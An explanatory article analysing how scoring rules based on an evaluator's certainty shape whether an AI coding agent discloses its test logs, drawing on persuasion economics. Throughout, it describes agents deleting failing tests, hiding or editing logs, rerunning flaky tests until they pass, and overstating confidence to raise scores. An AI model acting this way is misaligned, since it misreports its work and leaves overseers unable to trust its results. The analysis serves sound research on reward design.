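# Rewards that depend on how sure the evaluator is

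## How an evaluator's certainty gets into a score

A confidence-dependent reward is a score that depends on how sure the evaluator is, or on how sure the answer sounds, as well as on how good the evaluator expects the work to be. Courts, employers and companies that train AI systems all use such rewards. Developers usually use them because a grader in doubt is often mistaken, and a system in training can learn to produce whatever the grader gets wrong. But the system controls part of what the grader sees. It can make the grader surer by supplying evidence or by making the work look more certain than the evidence allows, and the same scoring rule may encourage either.

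### Agents, evaluators and beliefs

The agent is the AI system or person whose work receives a score and who gains from a higher score. The evaluator is whoever or whatever gives the score.

Scores shape an AI system most directly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the evaluator scores each one, and the training procedure makes answers above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), for example, uses eight answers per prompt and bases the size of each adjustment on the answer's distance from the group average. After many rounds, the model produces more of whatever raised the score. An agent's "choice" to show or hide something is therefore shorthand for a habit that the scores reinforce, and the model need not want a high score or understand the rule. Scores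 also have an indirect effect through ranking. Developers and customers compare models on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule) and favour the ones that do well, though the ranking itself doesn't change the model.

Where a result is easy to verify, the evaluator can be a program that compares the answer with a key or runs the code against test cases. Other work needs judgement, which people can supply. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, four maintainers of open-source software reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. Human judgement of this sort is noisy. The maintainers approved only 68% of another 47 changes, which people had written and the projects had already accepted.

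Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers and then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score meant to predict what people would prefer. An AI judge is a language model asked to grade another model's answers, commonly against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the task. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for its V4 series. On tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also acts as the judge and grades against rubrics. Most AI judges read only what they receive, but *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a kind that can retrieve documents, open files or inspect a running system before grading. An agent gains less by withholding evidence from such a judge, because the judge may find it anyway.

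The evaluator's belief, p, is the probability it assigns to the work being good after seeing what it is shown. With some AI judges, p can be read directly. Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose company built the judge they study, ask it whether an answer is correct and take the probability it assigns to "correct". They average over both orders of the options because the order affects the result. For human raters, p is an idealisation, as it is for most reward models, whose scores are meaningful only in comparison with those of other answers to the same prompt.

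An evaluator is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a 0.8 probability of being right are right. To improve their judge's calibration, Agnihotri and Kapoor adjust its probabilities with a two-parameter correction, which they fit to 1,024 answers already known to be right or wrong.

### A patch and its test logs

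Suppose a coding agent submits a patch, a change to a program's source code meant to fix a bug. A well-informed evaluator who sees only the patch would assign probability p = 0.6 that it works. The agent has also run a set of tests and can choose whether to attach the logs, which show which tests passed. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the logs are conclusive, so an evaluator who reads them moves to p = 1 if the patch works and p = 0 if it does not.

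The example is close to practice. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini Codex system card addendum*, the company trained its coding agent Codex to support its work by citing terminal logs and files. The product announcement, *Introducing Codex*, also lists test outputs. Real logs are seldom conclusive, since tests miss bugs.

The simplest rule sets the score equal to p, so the patch without logs gets 0.6. This score depends only on expected quality. Over a hundred patches like this one, an honest agent gets about 60 points whether it always attaches the logs or never does. Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward follows this rule, using the judge's corrected probability as the score.

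### Three ways for certainty to count

Certainty can enter a score through a rule on the evaluator's belief, through a cut-off, or through a rule on wording. Under a rule on belief, the evaluator can take marks off for its own doubt. The buyer of a used car does so when offering less for a car with no service history than for one that is, on average, no better but comes with full papers. A simple formula for a rule on belief is

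V(p) = p − λp(1−p),

where V(p) is the reward and λ sets the size of the uncertainty penalty. The product p(1−p) is zero when the evaluator is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. For the patch at p = 0.6 it comes to 0.24, so with λ = 1 the score drops from 0.6 to 0.36.

Training with reward models uses a similar formula. According to the literature review in *RewardUQ* (2026), the usual way to measure a reward model's uncertainty is to train several versions and take the variance of their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) analyses an established rule that subtracts λ times that variance from the average score. The rule lowers the score of an answer that exploits one model's error and that the other models rate poorly.

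However, disagreement between models is only part of the uncertainty that p(1−p) measures. Suppose one model gives the patch a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.4. Their average is 0.6, so p(1−p) is 0.24. The variance between the models accounts for 0.04 of that. The other 0.20 is uncertainty within the models, which a penalty on disagreement doesn't count. If both models gave 0.6, there would be no penalty, even though 0.6 is far from certain.

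When several evaluators grade the same answer, a rule on belief can also use certainty as a weight. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) have two AI judges rate each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. They read both the rating each judge gave and the probability it assigned to every possible rating. Each judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance), using the variance of those probabilities. If one judge is split evenly between 2 and 4, its average is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is one half. If the other judge assigns all its probability to 5, its variance is 0 and its weight is 1. The combined rating is 4.33, where a plain average would give 4. Doubt does not in itself lower the agent's score under this rule, because the weighting moves the score towards the surer judge's rating, whether that rating is higher or lower.

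A cut-off is harsher, because it gives credit only when the evaluator is sure enough. Prosecutors face one in criminal trials, where jurors who think guilt likely but still have reasonable doubt must acquit, so a nearly persuasive case achieves no more than a feeble one. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, train small language models under a similar rule. The model answers a short factual question or abstains with "I don't know", and an AI judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct. An answer rated above the threshold earns 1, an answer below it earns 0, and abstaining earns 0.5. Yue and Vance raise the threshold until the judge accepts a chosen share of the untrained model's answers. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it rated above 0.98, so an answer rated 0.96 earned 0, the same as an absurd one.

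A cut-off on certainty is different from a pass mark on quality, though the two are easy to confuse. The coding benchmark FrontierCode has a pass mark on quality. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how maintainers turned their own standards into grading criteria. Under version 1.1, since replaced, a patch that failed any "blocker" criterion scored zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. That rule penalizes a known defect, which the evaluator may be entirely sure of, rather than the evaluator's uncertainty.

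Finally, a score can depend on how the answer sounds. A job interviewer might mark a candidate down for saying "I think so, but I would want to check", which is a hedge, or wording that signals doubt. In *Kimi K2*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) report that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the model using a rubric for open-ended answers that prohibited disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong" and rewarded single, decisive answers. They note that, as a side effect, the model may overstate its certainty where caution would be more fitting.

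Definitions of hedging vary. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has AI judges rate responses on a scale from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (extreme hedging). Its grading prompts count opposing arguments as hedging, along with caveats and statements of uncertainty, so a response can count as hedged merely for presenting the other side.

Wording rules don't have to depend on p. A response could lose marks for the note "this should fix the crash, but I have not tested it on older systems" even though the evaluator's belief is 0.6 with or without it. The uncertainty penalty and the cut-off do depend on p, and a few values show how they differ.

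| Evaluator's belief p | Score equal to p | Uncertainty penalty, λ = 1 | Cut-off at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### The shape of the reward curve

On a graph with p on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis, a score equal to p is a straight line from corner to corner. The uncertainty penalty keeps both ends in place and lowers the middle, which turns the line into a convex curve. Convex means that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it.

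Convexity matters because it can raise the average score when beliefs spread out, even if the average belief stays the same. Suppose new evidence would move the evaluator from 0.6 to either 0.3 or 0.9, with equal chances. The average belief is still 0.6, but the average score under the penalty rises from 0.36 to (0.09 + 0.81)/2 = 0.45. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the scores on a convex curve is at least the score at the average belief.

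A concave curve bends downward and reverses the inequality. Changing the minus sign in the formula to a plus produces such a curve by adding a bonus for uncertainty. With λ = 1, the score at p = 0.6 is then 0.84, and the same spread of beliefs would lower the average to 0.75. Hahami and colleagues derive a rule from one set of assumptions in which doubt about the reward raises it, and a rule from another set in which doubt lowers it. The cut-off is neither convex nor concave because it is flat, then jumps, then is flat again, so whether spreading beliefs raises the average score depends on where they start.

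### Disclosure and manufactured confidence

Disclosure means giving the evaluator evidence that moves its belief towards the truth, whether the truth is good or bad for the agent. For example, an agent could attach the complete test logs, even if some tests failed. Manufactured confidence is certainty that the evidence does not support, either in the evaluator or in the wording of an answer. An agent could produce it by deleting the failing tests before the final run, or by writing "fully tested" above a patch it never ran.

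The same rule can reward both producing good logs and faking them. Under the penalty with λ = 1, raising the evaluator's probability p from 0.6 to 1 increases the score by 0.64, compared with 0.4 if the score were simply p. This larger gain strengthens the incentive for honest and faked logs equally. If the patch fails, an agent that provides honest logs loses the 0.36 it would have scored by providing none, while one that doctors them loses nothing unless the evaluator notices.

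Much depends on the evaluator. Theorists often assume a Bayesian evaluator, one that updates correctly and knows the agent's habits, so that its updated beliefs average out to its starting belief. If an agent attaches only passing logs, such an evaluator expects this and treats a missing log as a sign of failure. A grader that takes every log at face value can be misled by the selection. Much also depends on what the agent can do and how much effort it takes. A penalty on hedges might lead an agent to run one more test and report the result without qualification, or it might lead the agent to delete "I am not sure", which is less work.

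### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theorists make assumptions about the evaluator and the agent's options, then derive which habits earn the highest average score. If the algebra is correct, the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but the derivation cannot establish that a particular human rater or AI judge updates its beliefs as assumed.

A controlled experiment can test a real grader by changing only one thing. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) compared AI judges' verdicts on answers of known correctness, with and without phrases such as "I'm not sure". In the question-answering part, the judges also had a reference answer. Without it, a judge that marked down a hedged answer might only be reasoning well, because a hedge from a calibrated agent is a good reason to lower p. The reference answer makes the hedge irrelevant to judging whether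 the answer is right, so a systematic shift in the verdicts points to the wording. The experiment measures the grader's reaction, but not what an agent would learn from that grader over thousands of rounds.

Comparing training runs can show whether a reward caused a change in behaviour. Agnihotri and Kapoor start each run from the same small model, follow the same recipe and change only the reward. One of their rewards is a coin flip, to detect improvement that comes from training itself. In some runs, Yue and Vance also edit a grader's individual verdicts by hand, which lets them trace a habit in the trained model back to particular verdicts. Such comparisons establish causes only for the models, tasks and training lengths tested, and the experiments are often small.

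Benchmark records cover large, current models that few outsiders can retrain. Anyone can read a published scoring rule and work out how it scores a wrong answer, a hedge or an abstention. The rule's effect is much harder to determine from the results, because released models differ in size, data and training at the same time, and a model's rank also depends on who or what does the grading. METR brought in maintainers because SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark it examined, uses an automated grader, while in a working project a maintainer decides whether to accept a patch.

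## Theory: when an accurate evaluator makes disclosure pay

A Bayesian evaluator is the easiest to analyse because it accounts for the agent's habits and nobody can fool it. The agent still controls how much the evaluator learns. Economists study this choice as persuasion, and their central result is that the agent's best choice depends on the shape of the reward curve.

### Beliefs that average out to the prior

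The evaluator's prior, its belief before any evidence arrives, is 0.6 that the patch works. Suppose the agent runs a test that every working patch passes, along with half of the broken ones. Out of 100 patches, 60 work and pass, 20 are broken and pass, and 20 are broken and fail. A pass raises the evaluator's belief to 60/80 = 0.75, and a fail lowers it to 0. Since 80% of patches pass, the average belief is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, the same as the prior. The agent could choose an easier test to get more passes, but each pass would raise the evaluator's belief by less.

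Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a spread of beliefs Bayes-plausible if its average equals the prior. A Bayesian evaluator's beliefs always meet this condition, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it is the only constraint, since some test produces each Bayes-plausible spread. In their construction, a result that moves the evaluator from a prior p₀ to a belief q, and occurs with overall probability t, must appear with probability qt/p₀ when the patch works and (1−q)t/(1−p₀) when it doesn't. For a belief of 0.75 with probability 0.8, these probabilities are 1 and 0.5, as in the test just described.

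The agent can now look for the spread of beliefs with the highest average score among those that average out to the prior, which is much simpler than searching through every possible test.

### What the shape of the curve implies

Since the agent cannot change the evaluator's average belief, the best policy for each simple reward shape follows from Jensen's inequality. If the reward is linear in the belief, every policy gives the same expected reward. If it is convex, full disclosure is best because it spreads beliefs as far as possible, to 0 and 1. If it is concave, the agent does best by disclosing nothing.

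Many curves are neither convex nor concave. For these, Kamenica and Gentzkow use the concave closure, the lowest concave curve that never passes below V. It looks like a string stretched tightly over the graph. If evidence will move the evaluator's belief to one of two points, the agent's average score lies on the straight line joining the curve at those points. The closure traces the highest such lines, so its height above the prior is the best average score the agent can get. The agent should produce the beliefs where the closure touches V on either side of the prior. If the closure already touches V at the prior, the agent gains nothing by showing evidence.

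The curve can arise without an explicit formula. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist pays for a study to influence a politician, who sets whatever policy she expects to be best. The lobbyist wants the policy to be a weighted average of the truly best policy and some fixed extreme. If the truly best policy has more than half the weight, the lobbyist's payoff is convex and a fully revealing study is optimal. If it has less than half, the payoff is concave and the lobbyist should commission no study. The choice of study doesn't depend on how extreme the fixed target is, because the target changes the lobbyist's average payoff by the same amount whatever the study reveals.

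### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the outcome in full.

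The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation settles every case. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge puts the probability of guilt in those cases at exactly 0.5, so she convicts all 60. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

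The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher. The string runs straight from the origin to the corner of the step at (0.5, 1), so its height at a belief of 0.3 is 0.6.

The judge gains nothing from this truthful evidence. She is right about the 30 guilty defendants she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, so 70 of her 100 verdicts are correct. Acquitting everyone without an investigation would also have produced 70 correct verdicts.

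### Five rules applied to the patch

The same method shows what each scoring rule encourages when the prior is 0.6 and the logs are conclusive. These figures are derived from Kamenica and Gentzkow's result, but their paper contains no such example.

| Rule | Shape | Silence | Full disclosure | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score equal to p | Straight | 0.60 | 0.60 | Any, 0.60 |
| Uncertainty penalty, p − 0.5p(1−p) | Convex | 0.48 | 0.60 | Full disclosure, 0.60 |
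| Bonus for uncertainty, p + 0.5p(1−p) | Concave | 0.72 | 0.60 | Silence, 0.72 |
| Full marks from p = 0.5 upward | Step | 1 | 0.60 | Silence, 1 |
| Pass only at p = 0.9 or more | Step | 0 | 0.60 | Partial disclosure, 0.67 |

Under the uncertainty penalty, attaching the logs gains the agent 0.12 on average. In general the gain is λp₀(1−p₀), which is the whole deduction the evaluator would otherwise have made. Inconclusive evidence, such as the earlier split between 0.3 and 0.9, recovers part of it. The gain also limits how much effort the agent should put into testing. If running the tests takes effort equivalent to 0.05 marks, they are worth running only when λ is above about 0.21. When the prior is 0.95, the gain at λ = 0.5 drops to 0.024, so the penalty does least to encourage evidence about work the evaluator already trusts.

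The bonus reverses the incentive. The agent earns 0.72 by leaving the evaluator in doubt, and the logs would take away 0.12.

If a patch earns full marks whenever the evaluator's probability that it works is at least 0.5, it earns them without any evidence, since 60% of patches work. Evidence can only lower the expected reward, because it would expose the 40% of patches that are broken.

With the cut-off at 0.9, the agent's best policy is something in between. Suppose that 180 of 300 patches work and 120 are broken. The agent does best with a test suite that passes every working patch and misses one broken patch in six. Then 200 patches pass, 180 of them good and 20 bad. The evaluator's belief after a pass is 180/200 = 0.9, just enough for acceptance, so it accepts all 200. With a perfect suite, it would accept only 180. If the suite missed 21 broken patches instead of 20, the belief would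 fall to 0.896 and the evaluator would reject everything.

For any cut-off c above the prior, the best acceptance rate is p₀/c, so a higher cut-off makes the partial policy less attractive. At 0.98, the strictest level that one of Yue and Vance's judges used, the best rate is 61.2%, barely more than the 60% from full disclosure. A strict cut-off therefore comes close to rewarding full disclosure, as long as the prior stays below it. If the agent improves until 95% of its patches work and the evaluator knows this, a cut-off of 0.9 is already met and the best policy switches to silence. An agent could therefore learn to show its tests early in training and stop later under the same rule.

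### Doubt, diminishing returns and risk

The uncertainty penalty doesn't have to use p(1−p), which is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome and also the Brier score that a calibrated forecaster expects. For any concave measure of uncertainty U(p), V(p) = p − λU(p) is convex for every positive λ, because turning a concave curve upside down makes it convex and adding a straight line keeps it convex. Entropy, the standard measure in information theory, is concave. In bits, it is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is about 0.97 at p = 0.6. With λ = 0.5, silence would then earn only 0.11, while full disclosure would still earn 0.60.

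It is reasonable to require a measure of uncertainty to be concave, because honest evidence then never increases uncertainty on average, although a particular result may. A cruder rule might deduct a flat 0.1 whenever the belief is strictly between 0.1 and 0.9. Full disclosure is still optimal under this rule, because no policy can achieve an average score above the prior and conclusive evidence avoids the deduction. But weaker evidence can now lower the average score, which cannot happen with a concave measure. For example, if the prior is 0.95 and a test would move the evaluator to 1 two thirds of the time and to 0.85 otherwise, showing the result lowers the average score from 0.95 to about 0.92.

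One rule that looks similar has a different effect. A developer might give diminishing returns to expected quality, for example by setting the score to √p. That curve is concave, so the agent does better by withholding its logs, which scores 0.77, than by disclosing them, which scores 0.60.

The other rule is risk aversion over quality itself. Suppose a patch is equally likely to be a complete fix, with quality 1, or a partial fix, with quality 0.25, and the evaluator values each patch at the square root of its quality. The uncertain patch gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, while a patch known to have the same average quality, 0.625, would get 0.79, so the evaluator is risk-averse. If the agent reveals which kind of patch it is, the score is 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, which still averages 0.75. Disclosure doesn't change the expected score because the expected value of any fixed function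 of quality is linear in the probabilities. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same fact in their proofs, where the sender's payoff is linear in beliefs as long as the receiver's action stays the same.

An evaluator's dislike of gambles therefore gives the agent no reason to resolve them. To create that incentive, the reward has to decrease with the evaluator's remaining doubt, and a penalty on disagreement between reward models captures only part of that doubt.

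### When a more convex reward brings more disclosure

Developers often add a penalty to a reward that already has a complicated shape, and the sum may be neither convex nor concave. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2024) proves when a change to the reward leads the agent to choose more informative evidence.

Their condition compares the two reward curves one pair of beliefs at a time. If the straight line between two points on the old rule's curve never passes below the curve, an agent whose evaluator starts anywhere between those two beliefs is willing to split the evaluator's belief between them. The new rule is "coarsely more convex" if the agent is still willing to split in every such case, and still strictly prefers to wherever it did before. Adding any convex function to a rule, such as an uncertainty penalty, meets the condition.

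Curello and Sinander prove that when there are only two possibilities, such as a patch that works or doesn't, a coarsely more convex reward leads to evidence at least as informative, whatever the prior. They also prove the converse, that any change in the reward with this effect for every two-outcome prior must be a coarse increase in convexity.

"At least as informative" can mean equally informative. Suppose the cut-off is 0.9 and the evaluator also subtracts λp(1−p). With λ = 0.5, the leaky test suite earns 0.64 and full disclosure earns 0.60, so the agent keeps the leaky suite. Full disclosure becomes best only when λ exceeds 1/0.9, or about 1.11. With the cut-off at 0.5, any positive penalty makes the agent disclose something, but a small one doesn't make it disclose everything. When λ is small, the agent does best by proving that 60 of the 300 patches work and leaving the evaluator with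 a belief of exactly 0.5 about each of the other 240, half of which are broken. Full disclosure becomes best only when λ exceeds 2.

The guarantee is weaker when quality varies along a scale. Curello and Sinander find that when the score depends only on expected quality, a coarsely more convex reward never leads to strictly less informative evidence, but the new evidence may be more informative in some respects and less in others. In their counterexample, the agent reveals only whether quality is above or below a certain level under the original reward. Under the more convex reward, it reveals the lowest qualities exactly and groups the rest together, including some on both sides of that level. An evaluator who needed to know which side the work fell on would be worse off.

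This can be ruled out for every well-behaved prior only if the original curve has the "crater property", which roughly means that any valley in the curve is wide and shallow with steep walls. S-shaped and bell-shaped curves have this property, but curves with several separate peaks do not. A penalty large enough to make the whole curve strictly convex removes the problem, because full disclosure is then the best policy for any prior.

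Convexity can also come from a pass-or-fail evaluator whose cut-off the agent doesn't know. The agent's expected score at belief p is the probability that the cut-off is no higher than p. If the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that probability is p, and the agent is indifferent about how much information to provide. If strict cut-offs are more likely, with a density of 2c at cut-off c, the probability is p². That equals p − p(1−p), so an evaluator who is probably strict gives the agent the same incentive as an uncertainty penalty with λ = 1. Curello and Sinander's theorem covers shifts of this kind. If the distribution of cut-offs is single-peaked to begin with, a shift towards stricter evaluators, in a precise statistical sense, leads the agent to provide more information.

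### Choosing what to show after seeing it

All of these results assume commitment, meaning that the agent chooses a policy in advance and cannot hide or alter the outcome. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption for particular settings. For example, American prosecutors must by law hand over material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals accept randomised trials only if researchers registered them before enrolling anyone.

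Training alone does not commit a coding model to disclosure, even though it gives the model a fixed habit before any particular patch exists. The model normally reads its logs before it writes its report, and training scores each report separately. If a report that omits failing logs scores higher than one that includes them, training strengthens the omission, even when always disclosing them would earn more over a hundred patches. The uncertainty penalty with λ = 0.5 creates this conflict. Across all patches, disclosure earns 0.60 on average and silence earns 0.48. For a patch that has just failed its tests, disclosure earns 0, and silence earns 0.48 as long as the evaluator's belief stays at 0.6. The agent is committed if something outside the model enforces the policy, such as a test program that attaches every log automatically.

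However, a Bayesian evaluator would not leave its belief at 0.6. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and any statement on the label must be true. A label that promises at least six apples implies exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. A blank label implies an empty box. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best to state the true number. Economists call this unravelling, because the best sellers disclose to distinguish themselves from the silent ones, then the next best do the same, until nobody has a reason to stay silent.

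Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport it. In every sequential equilibrium, where the buyer must respond sensibly to any report, the salesman discloses everything relevant.

In the patch example, unravelling removes most of the differences between the smooth reward curves. Under the bonus for uncertainty, an agent that could commit to silence would earn 0.72. But an agent that sees its logs before deciding whether to attach them can't keep to that policy, because attaching good logs raises its score from 0.72 to 1. The evaluator therefore learns to treat a missing log as a failure, and the agent's average score falls to 0.60, the same as under full disclosure. Even a concave reward leads to full disclosure when the evaluator is this sceptical.

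### Where unravelling stops

Unravelling requires better results to earn better scores, which a pass-or-fail rule does not guarantee. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, note that a high-quality sender may not mind being grouped with worse ones if the receiver accepts them all. If confidence of 0.5 or more earns full marks, an agent with a working patch already gets 1 without disclosing its logs. Which equilibrium emerges then depends on how the evaluator interprets missing logs. Universal silence is one equilibrium, and universal disclosure is another if the evaluator takes missing logs to mean failure.

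Titova and Zhang also reconsider the prosecutor's 60% conviction rate. That figure requires him to present incriminating evidence against three in seven innocent defendants and exonerating evidence for the others. If he knows who is innocent before choosing what to show, he will present incriminating evidence every time. The judge would then put the probability of guilt at only 0.3 and acquit. The prosecutor can convict only the 30% of defendants whose guilt he can prove.

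This limit holds only when cases come in a few coarse types. Titova and Zhang prove that with two possible verdicts and finely varied cases, some equilibrium gives the sender as much as commitment would. Suppose broken patches fail in six equally common ways, one of which is a crash on older systems only. The agent can truthfully report "this either works or crashes only on older systems" for every working patch and every broken patch that fails this way. After reading the report, the evaluator believes with probability 0.9 that the patch works, so these patches pass the stricter cut-off, and the agent gets its two thirds without any commitment. A test suite that happens to skip older systems would have the same effect.

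The evaluator must also know that the evidence exists. Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and Grossman's customers know that the seller has counted the apples. Suppose instead that the agent has conclusive logs only half the time and discloses them only when they are good. Out of 100 patches, 50 have no logs, and 30 of those work. Another 20 have failing logs, which the agent hides. When the evaluator sees no logs, it puts the probability that the patch works at 30/70, or about 0.43, so the agent gains by hiding a failure. If logs existed 90% of the time, that probability would be 0.13, and the agent would gain much less.

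A very large uncertainty penalty could lead an agent to disclose bad news even here. When λ is above 2.5, every belief between 0 and 0.6 scores below zero, while certain failure scores exactly zero, so an agent with failing logs would attach them. The drawback is that a patch with a 30% chance of working would score worse than one known to be broken.

In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the observations, and there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer allows for this selection and is not deceived, but still knows less than the salesman. An AI judge that can read only part of a long test record would be in a similar position.

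### Hidden extra tests

An agent may privately choose which tests to run and then choose which results to show. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, divide commitment into three parts: the receiver knows which tests the sender ran, the sender reveals all the results, and the sender cannot fabricate any. They drop the first two and keep the ban on fabrication. They show that some equilibrium still gives the sender the full commitment payoff if the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action and the sender can always run at least one test.

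The sender reaches this result by repeating one test as often as possible and showing only the best result. The receiver expects this and discounts what it sees. In the paper's example, a buyer who starts at a belief of 0.5 will adopt a product only at 0.75 or more. With commitment, the seller can get it adopted two thirds of the time. If the number of available tests is instead random, with an average of two, the seller needs a stricter test, which a bad product passes only 20% of the time. Taken at face value, one pass would justify a belief of 0.83. But a bad product has a one in three chance of passing at least once, so the buyer's correct belief is 0.75, and the product is again adopted two thirds of the time. A coding agent that reruns an unreliable test until it passes does much the same thing, and an evaluator that knows this can correct for it.

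Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, are less optimistic about what the sender can achieve. In their model, the sender runs one public test and can then run more in private and hide the results. They call a belief credible if the sender would not gain by proving any possibility the belief leaves open. Suppose a receiver gives 0 marks below a belief of one third, 3 marks above two thirds, and 2 marks in between. A belief of one half is not credible, because the sender could privately run a conclusive test and show the result only if it was good, turning 2 marks into 3. If the best policy the sender could commit to produces a belief that is not credible, and the receiver is unsure enough about how many tests the sender can run, every equilibrium leaves the sender worse off than commitment would.

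The prosecutor's policy passes this check because a conviction is already the best outcome. The leaky test suite under the cut-off at 0.9 also passes, because an accepted patch gains nothing from further proof. Full disclosure passes because it leaves nothing uncertain. Silence under the bonus for uncertainty fails, because good logs would raise the score from 0.72 to 1. Private testing therefore weakens policies that depend on vagueness under a graded score, but not the pass-or-fail policies.

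The two papers reach different conclusions about some cases because they make different assumptions about unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem lets the receiver draw any conclusion from an unexpected disclosure, including one that contradicts the evidence. Dai and colleagues assume that proof always convinces the receiver. Their assumption is more plausible for conclusive test logs, because a proof that the patch works remains a proof whatever else the agent may have hidden.

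Dai and colleagues also show that the sender recovers the commitment payoff if the receiver knows exactly how many private tests are possible. The sender can run that many uninformative tests and show every result, which proves that nothing is missing. A developer could get a similar assurance more directly by having the test program record every run in a log the agent cannot edit.

### A shared prior and evidence that nobody can forge

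Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that sender and receiver start from the same prior. In training, the agent's opinion of its own work matters less than how often the work is good, because that rate determines the average score over many rounds. Assuming a shared prior therefore amounts to assuming that the evaluator's starting belief is accurate.

Suppose the evaluator starts at 0.6 but only 40% of the agent's patches work. When the score equals p, silence earns 0.60 and full disclosure earns 0.40, so the overrated agent is no longer indifferent and learns to withhold its logs. The penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers the score for silence to 0.48, which still beats disclosure. Disclosure earns more only if λ is above about 0.83. If 80% of the patches work instead, the agent is underrated. Disclosure then earns 0.80 under every rule in the table, and silence earns more only under the lenient cut-off at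 0.5. In general, full disclosure beats silence when the true success rate is higher than V(p₀). An evaluator that overrates the agent therefore needs a larger penalty to get the same evidence, and correcting its calibration would reduce that need.

Every result in this section also assumes that the agent cannot forge evidence. Grossman's seller cannot lie on the label, and Arieli and Stewart keep the ban on fabrication after dropping the other assumptions. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) cites models with weaker versions of the assumption, some of which give the sender a chance to alter a bad result, while others penalize lying. The paper itself identifies conditions under which making a sender's claims more verifiable has the same effect as giving her more power to commit. By default, a coding agent that can edit its own log files has neither verifiable claims nor the power to commit.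 If the evaluator knows that the agent can edit the logs, it gives them less weight, so honest logs earn less reward too. If it doesn't know, its beliefs no longer average out to the true rate, and the results above no longer apply.

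## Theory: when the evaluator can be misled or the agent can change the task

A Bayesian evaluator's beliefs average out to the agent's true success rate, so the agent can spread them out but cannot raise their average. Real evaluators are easier to influence because a confident summary may impress them, they may count one piece of evidence twice, and they often see only part of what the agent did. An agent that chooses its own approach to a task can also reduce the evaluator's doubt by doing work that is easier to check, even if that work is worse.

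### Raising belief without evidence

If the agent can slightly raise the evaluator's belief p without supplying evidence, perhaps by calling an untested patch robust, it gains roughly the increase in p times the slope of the reward curve. When the reward equals p, the slope is 1 everywhere. For V(p) = p − λp(1−p), the slope is 1 − λ + 2λp, which is above 1 once p exceeds one half.

With λ = 0.5, raising the evaluator's belief from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the score by 0.135, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the score by 0.075. Either change would add 0.10 if the score were equal to p. The penalty therefore strengthens the incentive to exaggerate when work already looks good and weakens it when work looks bad. This happens because the score is convex in p. The same convexity rewards disclosure to an accurate evaluator, so a developer cannot get one effect without the other.

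Which effect is larger depends on how far words alone can shift the evaluator's belief. For the patch that works with probability 0.6, an agent that always attaches conclusive logs averages 0.60. An agent that withholds the logs and writes a persuasive summary, raising the belief to q, gets V(q), so disclosure scores higher whenever V(q) is below 0.60. If the score equals p, any exaggeration beats disclosure. To beat disclosure with λ = 0.5, the summary has to raise the belief above 0.70. The threshold rises to 0.77 with λ = 1 and 0.85 with λ = 2.

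A larger penalty favours disclosure over mild exaggeration, even though it also increases the reward for some exaggerations relative to silence. Compared with silence, the penalty adds λp₀(1−p₀) to the value of both full disclosure and a lie that makes the evaluator certain, and adds less to a lie that leaves some doubt. But a lie that makes the evaluator certain still scores 1 every time, so no value of λ makes disclosure a better policy than such a lie.

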